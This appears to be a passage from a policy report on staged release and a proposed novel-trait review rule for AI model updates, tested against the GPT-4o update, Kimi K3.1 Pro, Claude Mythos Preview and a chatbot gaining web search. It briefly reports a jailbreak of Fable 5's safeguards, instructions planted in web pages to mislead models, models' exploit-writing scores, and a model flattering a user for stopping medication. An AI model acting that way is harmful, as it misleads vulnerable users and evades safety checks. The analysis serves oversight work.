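Evidence from real releases is limited. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a group of companies and agencies called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. The public version followed in June, so the group had about two months' head start. OpenAI also released GPT‑5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The law firm Spencer Fane writes that staged access is "quietly becoming the norm".

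The record is less encouraging for finding faults in the model itself than for giving defenders a head start. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet three days after release the government knew of the Amazon jailbreak. The months of limited access to Mythos Preview had not prevented this, perhaps because Fable 5's safeguards were stricter and partly new. Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing, so a short trial of Fable 5 among such partners might have revealed the jailbreak before the public had the model. That is a reasonable guess from one case, but a small trial can also mislead, as OpenAI's did before the GPT‑4o update.

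The choice of early users matters as much as their number. Security companies are good at finding jailbreaks but are unlikely to notice that a model flatters lonely people. Chatham House warns that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence about a model's risks. A regulator could require developers to include independent testers in the first stage of release and to publish the faults found at each stage, so that others could judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

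## How would a novel-trait rule have decided real model updates?

Someone has to decide which AI model updates need a staged release. Canada decides which crops need similar care by asking whether a plant has a new trait that could do harm, however the breeder produced it. The rule below applies the same test to AI models. No government has adopted or proposed it. We wrote it for this report to see how it would have classified updates whose effects are now known.

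### The rule

1. **Trigger.** A developer needs a review before releasing an update if the update gives a model an ability or tendency that is new to the market and could significantly affect safety. The method does not matter.
2. **Novelty.** An ability or tendency is new unless models on sale before 2025 had it to a similar degree, or a model that has it has since passed a review.
3. **Self-assessment.** The developer compares the update with the previous version, decides whether it needs review, and keeps the evidence in case the regulator asks for it.
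4. **Staged release.** During the review, the developer may offer the model to a limited group of users but may not publish its parameters.
5. **Repeated changes.** If an update repeats a change that the regulator has already reviewed in a similar model, or combines features it has reviewed separately, the developer only has to give notice. The regulator can ask for more.
6. **Later findings.** The developer monitors the model and immediately reports anything new about its risks. The regulator can then change the conditions or order a withdrawal.

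The rule leaves out the requirement in Canada's definition that someone intentionally selected, created or introduced the trait. AI developers did not intend some of the most important changes discussed below.

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency can ask a developer for a method of detecting the new plant and for reference material to check the method against. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a test that detects the new ability and for access to the version it reviewed. The agency also expects each monitoring plan to use indicators suited to the plant. Under a similar rule for AI, a model with new hacking skills would need different monitoring from one that had become more persuasive.

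| Update | Novel-trait rule | Computation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o, April 2025 | Review in principle, but probably not in practice | No new review |
| Web search added to a chatbot | Notice only | No new review |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Review, if the rule defines "the market" carefully | Unclear, because the developer published no figures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Review | Review |

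### Flattery and web search

The GPT‑4o update made the model so flattering that it praised a user for stopping medication. Earlier models had also flattered users, so only the degree was new. Canada can treat a large increase in herbicide tolerance as a novel trait, and by the same reasoning this update would have needed review.

OpenAI would probably not have asked for one. It had no launch test for sycophancy and its trial with users had gone well, so it could have declared in good faith that nothing relevant had changed. A limited first release would have resembled the trial it had already run. The duty to report later findings would have given regulators a record of the problem, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days anyway.

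A computation threshold would also have missed the update, since a single round of post-training adds little to a model's total computation. OpenAI did know that it had added a reward signal based on users' clicks. A process trigger that required broader tests after any change to the reward signals would have applied, but would have helped only if one of those tests measured flattery.

A new tool can extend a model's abilities without any training. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommends a comprehensive risk assessment for new features and gives the example of Mistral adding web search to its chatbot, Le Chat. The novel-trait rule would have been more lenient, requiring only notice from Mistral, because other companies' chatbots could already search the web. The regulator could still have asked for tests if the combination of the model and web search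 looked dangerous. Web pages can contain instructions planted to mislead a model, and a model that is good at hacking can do more harm if it can look up its target. OpenAI's wallet for personal agents would need a full review unless a reviewed agent could already spend money.

A computation threshold would never cover changes like these, and the novel-trait rule would cover them only when the model's developer made them, so a business that connected the same model to its own payment system would not have to notify anyone.

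### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and published the parameters in early November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute".

Moonshot tested whether its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

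The company had noticed that the model became better at exploiting flaws as post-training grew, and had tried to limit this ability by removing security-related material from two stages of training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but the post-training had included security tasks, so the skill was not entirely accidental.

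The test was probably small. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash, and all four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If there were 21 tasks, removing the material lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The jump from K3 was ten tasks, which would rarely happen by chance.

Government tests also point to a large jump. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed K3. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into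 a complete working attack. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range.

Whether this ability was new depends on what "the market" includes. Mythos 5 had it in June, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If the market includes every model and those models had passed a review, K3.1 Pro would not need one. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations and could shut it off, whereas anyone can download K3.1 Pro, remove its safeguards and keep it.

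Canada asks whether a trait is new to a particular species, because the same gene may be harmless in one plant and cause problems in another. A rule for AI should likewise compare open-weight models only with other open-weight models. DeepSeek's model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, but that would not make the ability familiar under the rule, because DeepSeek's model had never passed a review. If unreviewed models counted, the first company to carelessly release a model with a dangerous skill would exempt every later company from review for that skill.

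With the market defined in this way, K3.1 Pro would have needed a review, and Moonshot would have had to hold back the parameters. A review lasting 20 business days from 23 October would have ended on 20 November, about two weeks after Moonshot actually published the parameters. Even that might have been too short, because AISI didn't publish its results until 8 December, when people had been able to download the model for about five weeks.

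Moonshot did not publish how much computation it used, so it is hard to say whether this update would have crossed a computation threshold. If K3 was already above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that threshold would not have distinguished this update from a trivial one.

The review would still have missed changes made to the model afterwards. Someone who downloads it can train it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, and the resulting model might be better at hacking than the one the regulator tested.

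### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could find previously unknown software flaws and link several exploits into one attack. Anthropic reported that it had not specifically trained the model to do this. AISI counts the advances in long hacking tasks made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 that spring among the largest it has seen.

This is the easiest of the four cases. The hacking ability was new and plainly affected safety, so the rule would have required a review, whatever Anthropic had intended. A computation threshold would also have required one, because a new flagship model will almost always exceed it, but reviewers would not have known from the threshold to examine hacking. The staged release would have resembled Project Glasswing, the early-access group that Anthropic set up anyway.

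The rule works here because Anthropic had tested for hacking. If the model had unexpectedly become skilled at something nobody had tested, Anthropic would not have known to declare it.

Another weakness of the rule is that if Mythos Preview had passed its review first, the same hacking skill in GPT‑5.5 would no longer have counted as new, even though OpenAI's safeguards differed from Anthropic's. The lighter procedure for repeated changes works for crops because an approved gene usually behaves similarly in another plant of the same species. The danger from a hacking skill depends heavily on the safeguards around it, so even the lighter procedure would have to test them.

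### How many reviews at once

The Future Society judged that 61.1% of the 143 updates it studied could increase systemic risk. If all of those had needed review, the five developers would have submitted about 87 updates in 16 months, or roughly 5.5 a month. Suppose each review took 20 business days, the longest the EU's Code of Practice gives a developer to deliver an updated report after completing it. That is about 0.92 months. The average number of reviews under way is the number that begin each month multiplied by how many months each one lasts:

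5.5 × 0.92 ≈ 5

Each developer would have one review under way at any time, which a small agency could handle. The estimate is very sensitive to both figures. Health Canada's targets are 120 days for a food from a retransformed plant and 410 days for an unfamiliar food. Developers also update more often now, and by April 2025 they were changing their models' weights almost weekly.

| Length of each review | Reviews under way at the 2023–2025 pace | Reviews under way if all five developers update weekly |
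|---|---|---|
| 20 business days | 5 | 12 |
| 120 days | 21 | 52 |
| 410 days | 73 | 179 |

The second column assumes that the share needing review stays at 61.1%, which is probably too high. Many updates in the study, such as the release of Google's Gemini app on iPhones, were new to one product but not to the market. But the study also left out Moonshot, DeepSeek, xAI and many others.

If a developer updated its model every week, several more versions would be waiting by the time the regulator completed even the shortest review and approved one. The developer would probably respond by combining its updates into a monthly release, which could improve the reviews because officials would see how the changes interact.

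If each review needed ten people, five reviews would take 50 staff and twelve would take 120. Even the staff of 160 recommended for the EU's AI Office would struggle with twelve reviews, since they would have other work too. Governments have built much larger inspectorates. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Finding skilled people would be harder than finding the money, since many people who can test advanced models work for the companies that make them. AISI and CAISI have some of this expertise, as their work on K3 shows, but neither can order a developer to wait.

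Developers could pay for the reviews. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites an estimate that company fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. This money gives the agency enough reviewers, but the agency renegotiates the fees with the industry every five years and has to show the companies how it spent them. AI Now warns that this gives the companies leverage over their regulator. A fixed levy set by law would reduce that risk.

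### Traits that nobody can list

A general-purpose model has no finite list of traits, so a developer cannot check them all. Carpenter and Ezell see this as one of the main obstacles to regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. The FDA requires a company to test its drug and can refuse to let the company sell it. Researchers know most of the harms to look for in a drug, such as liver damage, and have measured them for decades, even though a drug could in theory do countless kinds of harm. AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour in a model with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

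They identify other poor fits, some of which matter especially for updates:

- **The product.** Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so regulators can combine reports about it. Models change with every round of training and every new tool, and an incident involving one version may reveal little about the next.
- **The tests.** A company can hardly hide a drug trial, because it must register the drug and work with hospitals. An AI developer can test a model privately and keep quiet about a bad result.
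- **Follow-up.** Even drug companies often neglect studies they have promised to do after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments.

The last figure matters for the rule's sixth part, because a duty to monitor and report achieves little if nobody checks whether the developer is complying.

AI Now draws a more favourable lesson from the FDA. It argues that a regulator has most power before a product goes on sale, because the company cannot earn anything from it until it complies. It also credits the FDA with much of what people know about drugs, since companies had to do the research to get their products approved. On this view, the lack of good tests for AI is a reason to require approval, because developers would then have to invent them. Carpenter and Ezell agree that a veto makes companies test more than they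 otherwise would, and that the FDA's standards developed alongside the science of clinical trials. But they doubt that the conditions for a workable system exist yet, mainly because AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk.

However, AI Now thinks the FDA's approval method works best for specific applications, such as a diagnostic tool, and is much harder to apply to general-purpose models because nobody knows all their uses in advance. For general-purpose models, it wants at least clear documentation and suggests financial regulation as a better guide.

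Canada's approach offers a partial answer. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency asks whether a plant could cause any of five kinds of harm, such as becoming a weed, rather than working from a list of traits. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether an update worsens any of the Code of Practice's four main risks. That would give developers a manageable set of questions, but they could still miss relevant changes. For example, a developer asked about harmful manipulation might test for political propaganda but overlook flattery.

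AI Now's argument is stronger for hacking. Several tests already exist, and a developer that needed approval would have good reason to improve them and make sure its safeguards worked. Carpenter and Ezell's caution applies more to tendencies such as sycophancy. A regulator would learn little about these from a developer's assurance that it had found nothing new, and would do better to have outsiders use the updated model freely and look for surprises.

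### Self-assessment and delay

Developers that judge whether their own updates are novel have an incentive to say they are not. Moonshot could have cited DeepSeek's score, or the higher scores of closed models, to argue that K3.1 Pro did nothing new. A public register of these decisions would let competitors and researchers challenge them.

The regulator could also test a sample of the updates that developers had declared familiar. About 56 of the 143 updates fell outside The Future Society's risky group, so checking one in ten would have added about six tests in 16 months. This would be easier than checking crops, because officials could test a hosted model remotely, without warning the developer.

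AI Now observes that large technology companies treat fines as a routine expense, so fines may not be enough to punish a false declaration. Delay could be a better deterrent. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA because they earn most from their newest products, which need the agency's approval. AI companies depend on new releases at least as much. A developer that misused self-assessment could lose the right to it for a year and have to wait for a review of every update.

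But delay also harms legitimate users. If OpenAI had needed a 20-day review before correcting GPT‑4o, the model would have kept flattering users for four more weeks. The rule should therefore let developers return to an earlier version or strengthen a safeguard immediately and report the change afterwards. Delaying a useful model also withholds its benefits. Moonshot argues that open access to K3.1 Pro helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

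Competition across borders makes this drawback worse. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A four-week wait that applied only to closed models would use up a noticeable part of that lead and leave defenders less time to prepare. A country could forbid Moonshot to sell K3.1 Pro there, but could not easily stop people from downloading it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider international agreement more important for AI than for medicines. They add that strict rules do not always give way to lax ones, since European drug regulation moved towards the stricter American standards.

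The case for waiting is strongest when a developer is about to publish a model's parameters. If the developer hosts the model instead, a regulator could often allow the update to reach a growing share of users during the review.
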